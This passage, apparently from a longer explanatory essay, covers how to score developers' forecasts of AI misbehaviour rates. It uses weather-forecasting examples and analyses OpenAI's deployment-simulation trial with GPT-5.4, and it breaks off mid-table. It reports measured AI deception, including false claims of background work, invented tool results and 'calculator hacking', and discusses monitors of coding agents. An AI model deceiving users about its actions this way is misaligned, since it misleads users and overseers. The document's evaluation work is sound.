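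Forecasters can't control uncertainty, and it can make comparisons between them unfair. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared rain forecasts from three American providers in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. Two forecast for 12-hour periods and the third, CustomWeather, for 24-hour periods. In the cool half of the year, rain fell in about 22% of the shorter periods and 31% of the longer ones, so CustomWeather would have had a worse Brier score even with equal skill. The paper used skill scores instead. With AI the distortion could be much larger. If false claims occurred in only 1% of tasks, an evaluator who forecast 1% every time would score 0.0099, twelve times better than the skilled evaluator in the table.

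### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful, like the one who gave a 37% chance of rain every day. Foster and Vohra (2011) show in *Calibration* that calibration can favour the less useful of two forecasters. Suppose dry and wet days alternate. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 0% before each dry day and 100% before each wet day. A forecaster who says 10% before dry days and 90% before wet days is miscalibrated, although those forecasts are more useful for planning than a constant 50%. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the three sensibly, giving 0 to the perfect forecasts, 0.01 to the 10% and 90% forecasts, and 0.25 to the constant 50%.

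Staying calibrated over a long period does not prove that a forecaster knows anything, even if its probabilities vary. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may choose its forecasts partly at random can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing what causes them.

The forecaster has to randomize, because if Nature could foresee each forecast, it could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise, and the forecasts would be badly calibrated. The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using to choose the weather, it could announce them, rounded to the nearest 1%, and would end up calibrated to within about 1%. By the minimax theorem of game theory, whatever a player in this kind of game can secure after learning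 the opponent's random strategy, it can also secure beforehand with a suitable random strategy of its own. The forecaster can therefore end up calibrated to within about 1% whatever Nature does, using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

An ignorant forecaster can also pass stricter tests, such as those that check calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days after rain. Foster and Vohra describe a general result by Alvaro Sandroni that covers any test that is decided after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with equally high probability.

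Proper scores also cannot show whether a lone forecaster is good. A score of 0.1210 on those programming tasks might be the best anyone could achieve, or it might be mediocre, and the verifier would need to know the true probabilities to tell. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters. An AI developer is unlikely to attempt the strategies in these proofs, some of which would need enormous amounts of computation. The developer could look well calibrated far more easily by repeating the last model's rates whenever little has changed. The verifier can guard against both tactics by scoring a baseline or a rival forecaster on the same events.

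### Brier and log scores at low rates

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. The choice between them matters little for everyday chances of rain, but a great deal for misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, but its developer forecasts once in 1,000,000. An honest forecast would have an expected Brier score of about 0.0001 per reply. The hundredfold error adds (0.0001 − 0.000001)², or about 0.00000001, making the expected score 0.01% worse. Under the log score, an honest forecast would have an expected score of about 0.00102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the same error adds about 0.00036 nats, making it more than a third worse.

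The figures are easier to read when added up over a million replies. The true forecast then has an expected total of about 100 on the Brier score and 1,021 nats on the log score. Wrong forecasts add to this as follows:

| Forecast per 100,000 (true rate 10) | Error | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 times too low | 0.0098 | 362 |
| 1 | 10 times too low | 0.0081 | 140 |
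| 19.9 | twice too high | 0.0098 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 times too high | 0.81 | 670 |

The Brier penalty depends on the difference between the forecast rate and the true rate, so it is nearly the same for telling the public that a danger is a hundred times smaller than it is as for telling them it is twice as large. The log penalty is twelve times larger for the understatement. The Brier score is strictly proper, so it still favours the truth here, but the advantage is so slight that it would vanish if someone rounded the scores to three decimal places or averaged them with those of more common events.

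The choice of score can also change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000, and one developer forecasts 0.1 while another forecasts 25. The first developer wins on the Brier score because 0.1 is closer to 10 than 25 is, but the second wins on the log score, with an added penalty of 58 nats per million replies against the first's 362. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so the developer and its judges have to agree on the score before they know the outcomes.

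For rare misbehaviour the log score is the better choice, but it does not favour caution. In the table, a forecast ten times too high adds almost five times as much to the expected penalty as one ten times too low. This gives a developer no reason to shade its forecast, because an honest forecast still minimises the expected penalty. But a regulator who fears understatement more than overstatement cannot rely on the log score alone to address that concern.

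### Forecasts of zero

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the log penalty is infinite, and no number of later successes can bring the average back down. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is 1, which adds a millionth to the average over a million replies.

The infinite penalty is harsh, but saying a language model will "never" do something is a very strong claim, and a developer seldom has grounds for it. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) advises rain forecasters to avoid 0% and 100% for a similar reason, because a single contrary day makes either forecast miscalibrated.

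A zero often gets into a forecast by accident. A developer tests 100,000 replies, finds no case of some misbehaviour, and copies the observed rate into the forecast. Jeffreys smoothing prevents this. If *K* of *N* replies show the misbehaviour, the developer forecasts

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

This is like adding one imaginary reply that counts as half a case of misbehaviour. In Bayesian terms, the forecast is the expected rate after the test, starting from a standard prior (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½). If the test finds no cases in 100,000 replies, the forecast is 0.5 per 100,000. If it finds 40, the forecast is 40.5, so the adjustment hardly matters when there are many cases. The older Laplace smoothing, (*K* + 1) / (*N* + 2), adds twice as much.

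When a test finds no cases, the smoothed forecast depends only on the size of the test. It is 50 per 100,000 after 1,000 replies and 0.05 per 100,000 after a million. Smoothing also cannot correct for a test that uses the wrong prompts. As one of their comparisons, Williams and colleagues estimated the rate of extremist content in GPT-5.4 from the scores on the challenging prompts, where none of the earlier models had failed. Smoothing kept the logarithms finite, but the estimate was 0.1 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 4.6.

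### Scoring a rate, and averaging over behaviours

A developer usually forecasts a rate for the whole deployment, not a separate probability for each reply. The log score handles this by giving every reply the same probability *p*. If graders label *K* of *N* replies as misbehaviour, the total penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Statisticians call this the binomial negative log-likelihood (leaving out a term that does not depend on the forecast). It measures how surprising the count is if the forecast is right. Dividing by *N* gives a penalty per reply, the form Williams and colleagues chose for their formal tests. The formula treats replies as independent, which they are not if one angry user provokes twenty of them. The score is still proper, because the expected total penalty is the sum of the expected penalties for each reply, whether or not the replies are related. But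 when replies are related in this way, the count varies more by chance than the binomial formula implies.

When a developer forecasts many behaviours and averages the penalties, errors about rarer behaviours count for less. At low rates, the expected penalty added by being wrong by a given factor is proportional to the true rate. Forecasting half the true rate, for example, adds about 0.19 times that rate. The same twofold understatement therefore adds a hundred times as much for a behaviour seen 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one seen 3 times.

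Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.3 cases of extremist content per 100,000 replies and measured 4.6, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5. For fabricated facts they forecast 127.2 and measured 322.3, a factor of 2.5. The error for fabricated facts was proportionally smaller, but it added about 40 times as much to the penalty, relative to a perfect forecast, as the error for extremism did. If the score is a plain average over categories, a developer could offset a very inaccurate forecast for extremism, or for sexual content involving minors, with a slightly better forecast for fabricated facts.

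Reporting each error as a factor avoids this, since a factor of 3 means the same whether a behaviour is rare or common. Williams and colleagues use factors for most of their descriptions, with Jeffreys smoothing to keep them finite, but say that the measure does not suit statistical testing. It is also improper when cases are few. Suppose a developer correctly believes that a sample will contain one case on average. If it forecasts one case, it can expect to be wrong by a factor of 2.05, but if it forecasts 1.3 cases, it can expect a factor of 1.97. The gain from overstating the forecast is small here, and a table of factors, one for each behaviour, is still the easiest format for readers to understand, so it should appear beside the proper score.

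### Severity weights

We can stop common behaviours from dominating the total score by weighting each behaviour by how much harm it does. If extremist content gets a weight of 100 and invented facts a weight of 1, errors in forecasting extremist content will show in the total. The weighted total is still proper, because multiplying proper scores by positive constants and adding them never rewards dishonesty. The developer or its regulator has to fix the weights beforehand, because they must not depend on the forecasts or the outcomes.

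Weights that depend on what happens destroy propriety. Suppose a regulator decides that missed disasters matter most and multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event occurs. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* now minimises its expected penalty by announcing

10*q* / (10*q* + 1 − *q*)

If it estimates a 10% chance, its best forecast is 53%. Scoring forecasters only after disasters is the extreme case, because the best forecast is then always 100%.

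It is better to ask for an honest probability and to allow for the severity of the outcome when deciding what to do. Some people would welcome an exaggerated probability as a margin of safety, but a reader would have to undo the exaggeration to learn what the forecaster believes, and would overreact if unaware of it.

A score can concentrate on what matters and still be proper. Waghmare and Ziegel review such scores, including some for severe weather that change how outcomes are compared instead of multiplying the result. For example, a verifier interested only in storms can treat every wind below 80 km/h, whether forecast or observed, as if it were 80. Other scores reflect the costs of a particular decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and prevents a failure that would cost 20, so it is worth having if the chance of failure is above 5%. The verifier charges the forecaster 1 for any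 forecast of 5% or more. For a lower forecast, the charge is 20 if the failure happens and nothing if it does not. Honest forecasting minimises the charge a forecaster should expect, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 6% and 60% lead to the same action and get the same charge.

Heavy weights magnify luck along with error, even when the weighted score is proper. If a misbehaviour has a true rate of 3 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies will contain no cases about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time. With a weight of 100, that chance variation could determine which developer looks like the better forecaster. No weighting can make a proper score a good measure of forecasts for the most extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, two distributions can have arbitrarily close expected scores and still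 differ in how fast the chance of extreme values falls away. A verifier who cares about rare, severe failures should publish counts of them separately, however the total is weighted.

### The wet bias

The Weather Channel's forecasts are a well-known example of overstating the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim collected about 169,000 of its rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged a 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the bias was mainly in the low probabilities.

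Nate Silver's article *The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (2012) gave a commercial explanation for the channel's bias towards forecasting rain. Like the Salt Lake City forecasters, the channel could expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected dry weather. The blog post *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, said that if its forecasts had no such bias "we'd probably be in trouble". According to the same passage, the channel avoided forecasts of exactly 50%, which might seem indecisive, and moved them to 40% or 60%. Bickel and Kim's data fit this. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 95 gave a 50% chance and 4,082 gave 60%.

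Viewers annoyed by unexpected rain have the same effect as the regulator who multiplies the penalty when the event occurs. Under a Brier penalty, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5.5% will announce 20% if missed rain is penalised about 4.3 times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for people caught without an umbrella, though nobody has measured it.

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, blamed the channel's software rather than its audience. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of adjusting the probability directly. A program then made the smallest changes needed for the probabilities to match the description. It counted anything up to 29% as dry and seemed to treat all such probabilities as nearly the same. The eight-day forecasts came straight from computers, so the shortage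 of 50% forecasts at that range may not have been deliberate either.

The two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to fix a tool whose errors please its customers. The bias also changed over time. In the larger study of forecasts from 2008 to 2010, Bickel and colleagues found that the channel's day-ahead forecasts for the warm half of the year were too high by 0.6 percentage points on average, down from 6.4 in the earlier data. For the cool half, the excess had grown from 1.4 points to 3.2.

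A proper score detects this kind of bias. On the days marked 20%, the excess added 0.145², or 0.021, to a Brier score that would otherwise have been 0.052. But the channel's income came from viewers who never saw its Brier score. An AI developer faces the opposite commercial pressure, towards low numbers. If a low number wins sales at release, and the bad score arrives weeks later and has no consequences for the developer, even a strictly proper score will not keep the developer honest.

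## Writing a forecast about a model that can be checked

To score a forecast, people have to know exactly what to count. Suppose a company announces that its new assistant "rarely deceives users", without defining "rarely" or "deceives" or saying which version it means. If critics then collect a thousand deceptive replies, the company can answer that a thousand is few among many millions, that half were honest mistakes, or that they came from a version it has since withdrawn.

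### From a claim to a forecast

"Deceives" is the hardest word to pin down. Williams and colleagues divide deception into several behaviours and grade each separately. GPT-5.4 falsely told users that it was working in the background in 8.3 of every 100,000 replies, but misstated or invented the results of tools, such as its web browser, in 206.8. A single deception rate would mostly reflect the commonest behaviours, so the company should forecast one at a time. Here is an invented example:

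| Element | What the company fixes before release |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The reply states that the assistant has done something, such as running a program or reading a file, and the system's log shows that it has not |
| Labelling rule | A named version of a grader model applies written instructions. Presenting half-finished work as finished counts; an honest factual mistake does not |
| Unit | One reply |
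| Population | A random sample of 100,000 replies to users of the public app, excluding business customers |
| Safeguards | All filters on, counting only replies that reach the user |
| Period | The 7th to the 21st day after release |
| Forecast | The grader will flag 250 replies per 100,000, with an 80% chance of a figure between 150 and 400 |
| Changes | If the company replaces the model or alters a filter, counting stops that day. With fewer than 20,000 replies by then, the forecast is void |

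The labelling rule has to cover awkward cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, shows the score on difficult prompts about hate falling from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

The choice of unit can make the same behaviour look rare or common. If false claims of this kind occur at random at a rate of 250 per 100,000 replies, a person who receives 1,000 replies in a year has a 92% chance of getting at least one. Measured progress also depends on the unit. OpenAI found that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because each response made more claims.

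A forecast that is right for one population may not apply to another. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from software that calls the model directly. A firm building a product on GPT-5.4 would therefore learn little about its customers from these forecasts.

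Safeguards also affect how a forecast can be checked. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would be marked as potential harassment. This estimate was for the model without the company's other protections, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in actual use. Either rate is reasonable to forecast, but to check the rate without protections, the developer must keep and grade the replies that its filters block.

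The forecast has to fix the period in advance because rates drift. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, so a developer who could choose the fortnight afterwards could choose one with favourable results. Some of that variation may come from developers changing a model's standing instructions while people are using it, so the forecast also needs a rule about changes. The developer should publish a list of void forecasts, because otherwise it could escape a bad score by issuing a small update to void a forecast.

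### When the grader makes mistakes

Even with these terms settled, the count depends on the grader. Two numbers describe its errors. Recall is the share of real cases that it flags, which meteorologists call the hit rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. (Finley's false alarm ratio was different, because it divided the false alarms by the number of alarms.)

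Take a misbehaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, and a grader with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. In 100,000 replies we can expect:

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,940 | 99,941 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The grader's reported rate is almost six times too high, and 85% of its flags are wrong. These false flags also make improvement harder to see. If the next model halved the true rate to 5, the reported rate would fall only from 59 to about 54.5.

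The standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from writing down what the grader reports:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that is (59 − 50) / (0.9 − 0.0005), or 10 per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends making this correction and estimating the two error rates from replies that people have also labelled.

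When the rate is low, a small error in the grader's estimated false positive rate can change the corrected rate a lot. If the false positive rate is 0.05% but the developer believes it is 0.04%, the corrected rate is 21 per 100,000. If the developer believes it is 0.06%, the corrected rate is below zero. If people label 10,000 harmless replies and 100 harmful ones to measure the grader's errors, the 95% margin around an estimate of 10 per 100,000 is roughly 50 either way, by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about false positives. To reduce the margin to 5, people would have to label about 950,000 harmless replies, and the graded sample would also have to grow.

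Having people read the flagged replies takes far less work. They would find that about 9 of the 59 are real, and dividing 9 by the recall of 0.9 gives 10 again. This method doesn't require the false positive rate. However, privacy rules may prevent staff from reading the conversations.

Recall is harder to establish, because the cases a grader misses are mixed in with harmless replies. Developers usually measure it on cases they already know about, which may be easier to spot. OpenAI tested a monitor for misbehaving coding agents on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as serious, and it flagged them 97.6% of the time. It flagged 63 borderline transcripts 69% of the time. When the company removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate an unforeseen kind, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious.

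If a grader with poor recall reports no faults, correcting for recall doesn't help, because zero divided by any recall is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about AI agents that handle transactions, describes such a case and concludes that a near-zero count from a weak grader gives no information about the true rate. It also warns against mixing units. A formula for a rate per reply needs the grader's recall for single replies, not its recall for types of fault.

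The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new model's replies as on the replies that people labelled. It divides by Peirce's score, which is recall minus the false positive rate, so a small score magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a grader whose Peirce's score on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better.

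A high Peirce score doesn't guarantee a safe correction either. The grader in the worked case scores 0.8995, which looks excellent, because false alarms barely lower the score when events are rare. A reader should therefore also compare the false positive rate with the rate being forecast.

Graders' errors can depend on the model being graded in other ways. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that grader models tend to favour long answers and answers from models of their own family. A new model could therefore seem better behaved just because it writes longer answers.

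Observation error is a smaller problem for meteorologists. A gauge that wrongly recorded rain on 0.05% of dry days would do almost no harm in a town where it rains one day in five. For something that happens one day in 10,000, the same error rate would produce about five false records for every true one. Rain gauges also work the same way whichever computer model made the forecast, and forecasters seldom build the gauges themselves.

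In AI, the same grader often produces both the forecast and the observation, so its errors can make a forecast look good. In the worked case, a developer who knew that the grader wrongly flags 50 harmless replies in 100,000, but knew nothing about the new model, could forecast 50 and come within about 15% of the reported 59. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they are predicting the grader's count or the corrected rate. The invented forecast above predicts the count, which is easier to check but less informative about deception.

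### Replies that come in groups

Suppose the 100,000 replies went to 10,000 users, ten each. Replies to the same user tend to be alike, and a correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than replies to different users) to 1 (all the same). For a rare behaviour, a correlation of 0.2 means that when one reply to a user shows the behaviour, each of the other replies to that user has about a 20% chance of showing it too.

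The design effect is the factor by which this grouping inflates the variance of the measured rate. For groups of equal size it is

1 + (replies per user − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 100,000 replies therefore carry as much information as 100,000 / 2.8, or about 36,000, independent ones. If the true rate in the invented forecast were 250 and the replies were independent, the measured rate would fall within about 31 of the true rate 95% of the time. With grouped replies, the margin is 52.

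Social scientists have long adjusted for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the adjustment to language model evaluations. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) was 3.05 times larger after he accounted for the grouping. The test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the factor was 1.88.

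When the groups are uneven, a verifier can use a cluster bootstrap, which means drawing whole users at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this with the correction for grader error. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar, with a recall of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew whole papers, redrew the grader's two error rates to reflect the uncertainty in them, and applied the correction. The same method would suit a forecast of misbehaviour, but the grader would need a lower false positive rate, because 3.2% would produce about 3,200 false flags in every 100,000 replies.

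Williams and colleagues treat each reply as independent when they calculate error bars. Their sample was drawn at random from a very large product, so it may include few repeat users, and the error bars may be only slightly off. They could be far off for business customers or coding agents, where one account can generate thousands of replies. Drawing one reply per user would avoid the problem, but it would underrepresent heavy users unless the verifier weighted the results.

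Official guidance has moved in the same direction. The AI Security Institute has proposed hierarchical models, which estimate variation at several levels at once, such as between users and between one user's replies. In 2025 the institute suggested using related models to assess a grader together with the model it grades. In the United States, Keller and colleagues advise evaluators to state their statistical model and its assumptions. Their mixed models give narrower margins of error than simple averages but require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

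The guidance does not yet cover forecasts like those in this section. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers benchmark tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on behalf of ten members including the UK and the US, tells evaluators to check graders against human judgements, record the model version and safeguards, and report uncertainty. That advice applies here too, but the document expressly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a forecast of misbehaviour is about.

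### Why the forecast should be a range

A forecast needs a likely range as well as a single number. If a developer forecasts 250 and measures 320, how good the forecast was depends on how sure the developer was. Decision-makers also need the range, because 250 with a likely range of 150 to 400 calls for different precautions from 250 with a range of 50 to 2,000.

A forecast's range must allow for more than sampling error. If GPT-5.4's true rate of harassment had been the forecast 36.5 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 independent replies would have given a rate between 32 and 41 about 95% of the time. A design effect of 2.8 would widen this to between 29 and 44, but the measured rate was 63.4. Most of the error must have had another source, such as a change in what users asked or a difference between the simulation and the real product.

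A developer can estimate the size of such errors from its past forecasts, though no formula gives it. If 80% of those forecasts were wrong by less than a factor of two, an 80% range for the next one can run from half the central figure to twice it. A developer without a record has to guess, and should choose a wide range. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, observed that track records for forecasts of AI capabilities did not yet exist, and argued that regulators should make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For a forecast, the list would include the assumption that next month's users will resemble last month's.

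A verifier can check ranges as it would an ensemble, by counting how many outcomes fall outside them. It can also penalise width to stop a developer from making every range enormous. A proper score for an 80% range, where lower is better, is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. If the outcome is 450, a range of 150 to 400 scores 250 + 500 = 750, while a range of 100 to 600 scores 500. If the outcome is 300, the narrower range scores 250 and the wider one still scores 500.

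### Fixing the terms in advance

A developer that has seen the outcomes can make its forecast look more accurate without changing it. It can decide that mild insults are not harassment, drop a behaviour as badly defined, or exclude one prolific user as an abuser of the service. Each decision may be defensible and made in good faith. Preregistration prevents this by putting the forecast, definitions, exclusions and scoring rule on a dated public record before the developer sees the outcomes.

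The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model starts. That would discipline the evaluators, but outsiders also need the record to be public. If publishing a grader's instructions would help people evade the grader, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone later shown the instructions can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has altered them.

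The grader must stay frozen, including the model behind it. Companies that serve AI models sometimes change a model's configuration without changing its name. A verifier can detect this by running the grader twice on the same few thousand labelled replies, once when the developer makes the forecast and again when the verifier measures the outcome. If the grader's error rates have shifted, part of any difference between forecast and outcome may be due to the grader.

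Freezing a grader also preserves its mistakes, as it would have done with the translated hate speech. When someone discovers a mistake late, the developer should publish the results under both the original and corrected rules and explain the change. Williams and colleagues had to report several versions of their results for such reasons, as the next section describes.

### A checklist for readers

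Someone judging another person's forecast can ask:

1. Could two strangers apply the labelling rule to the same reply and usually agree?
2. Is the rate per claim, reply, conversation, task or user?
3. Whose use does it cover, over which dates, and with which safeguards on?
4. What happens to the forecast if the developer changes the model?
5. What are the grader's recall and false positive rate on this model's replies, and is the false positive rate well below the forecast rate?
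6. How many separate users or tasks are in the sample, and does the margin of error allow for grouping?
7. Is there a range, and does it allow for changes in use as well as chance?
8. Which baseline must the forecast beat?
9. Where is the dated record, and does it include forecasts that failed or became void?

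## The fullest trial so far: OpenAI's forecasts of its own models

OpenAI's trial with GPT-5.4 would meet about half of the items on that checklist. Williams and colleagues chose twenty behaviours, a measuring period, two baselines and a scoring rule before looking at any outcomes, and they published their failures as well as their successes. But they forecast single rates without ranges and did not account for replies that come in groups.

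The researchers call their forecasting method deployment simulation. Three of them had described an earlier version in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. The GPT-5.4 study uses slightly refined versions of that post's categories of misalignment, meaning conduct such as deception that neither the developer nor the user wants. In April 2026 OpenAI said its research to date could predict whether a rate would rise very sharply, a more modest claim than predicting the rate itself.

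### How deployment simulation works

Imagine that someone asked GPT-5.2 to draft a cover letter and then complained that the draft was too stiff. The simulation deletes GPT-5.2's second draft and has GPT-5.4 write one instead. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes the rest. The part it keeps is called the prefix.
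2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close to the real product as the developer can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any important discoveries to its list, freezes the graders' instructions and measures how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
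5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the developer publishes the comparison.

Williams and colleagues write "5.4 → 5.2" when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. They also ran simulations such as 5.4 → 5.4, in which a model answers prefixes from its own conversations.

The method simulates one reply at a time, always continuing a conversation that the old model shaped. It can therefore miss effects that build up over several turns. If the new model is ruder, for example, real users may lose their tempers and provoke worse replies later on. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

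The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases:

| Model | Conversations | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 200,000 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | about 200,000 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 200,000 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 700,000 | 12 to 26 March 2026 |

All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they reply. Eleven of the twenty behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or advice on violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception. For these, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, so it can detect when a model presents something as true after writing in its reasoning that it is false.

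Only the GPT-5.4 figures are strictly forecasts. The researchers produced the figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the outcomes existed.

### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are deliberately difficult tests covering nine kinds of disallowed content. Tracking each kind across three changes of model (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4) gives 27 cases. The measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in 7.

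Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect test score on that topic, so the prompts predicted no change. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the prompts were right nine times and simulation eight. Both methods predicted a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

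Accuracy on the large changes is of limited use for planning, because a developer cannot know before release which rates will change a lot. The developer can, however, see which *simulated* rates differ a lot between the old and new models. In 12 of the 27 cases they differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 10 of those 12 the real rate moved in the predicted direction. That is a good record, but only four of the 12 cases involve GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective.

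These predictions of direction compare two simulations, one with the old model and one with the new. If the simulation makes both models look 30% better behaved than they are, the error cancels out in the comparison, but it remains when the developer forecasts the rate itself.

### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and warns that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger.

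The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and pooling them makes a forecaster look better, as pooling the wet and dry towns did. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with its measured rates, but GPT-5.2's old rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with those same rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

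The registered test used the log score, and the forecasts did not beat "same as the last model" on that either. Simulation had the lower penalty on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Williams and colleagues calculated that if a coin toss had decided the sign of each behaviour's difference, the average would be at least as favourable to simulation 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The trial therefore gives no evidence that simulation is better overall than repeating the old rates.

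The researchers attribute this partly to stability, since GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and partly to a fixed bias in their simulation. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of 11 behaviours. It was closer for only 3 of the other 9. The explanation is reasonable, but this comparison again sorts the behaviours by an outcome that nobody knew beforehand. The forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and for these a developer would have had to choose between the two. Simulation scored better on four and the old rate on the other four.

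The best of the eight was a success. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented the results of its tools in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave a forecast of 198.2, close to the measured rate of 206.8. A developer relying on the old rate would have missed a roughly threefold rise in this form of deception.

The errors were also mostly underestimates, which matters for safety. Eight of the eleven forecasts for disallowed content were too low, two were too high and one was exact.

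### Calculator hacking, scored by hand

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did arithmetic in the browser and presented it as searching. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0.

At such low rates the log penalty for a count becomes simpler. For 100,000 replies it is close to

measured cases × −ln(forecast rate) + forecast cases

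For the simulation this is 35.2 × 10.98 + 1.7, or 388 nats. For the old rate it is 35.2 × 9.12 + 11.0, or 332. The simulation therefore did worse by about 56 nats per 100,000 replies, or 0.00056 per reply. The researchers, using unrounded rates, get 0.00057. A perfect forecast would have scored 315, so error accounts for 17 nats of the old rate's score and 73 of the simulation's.

Chance in the simulation cannot explain the miss. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means graders flagged about three replies. That count is hard to reconcile with a true rate much above 4 or 5 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.

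The same calculation for every behaviour shows how few of them decide the average. Here are the five largest differences, in nats per 100,000 replies, with a plus sign where simulation did worse than the old rate:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Old rate | Measured | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
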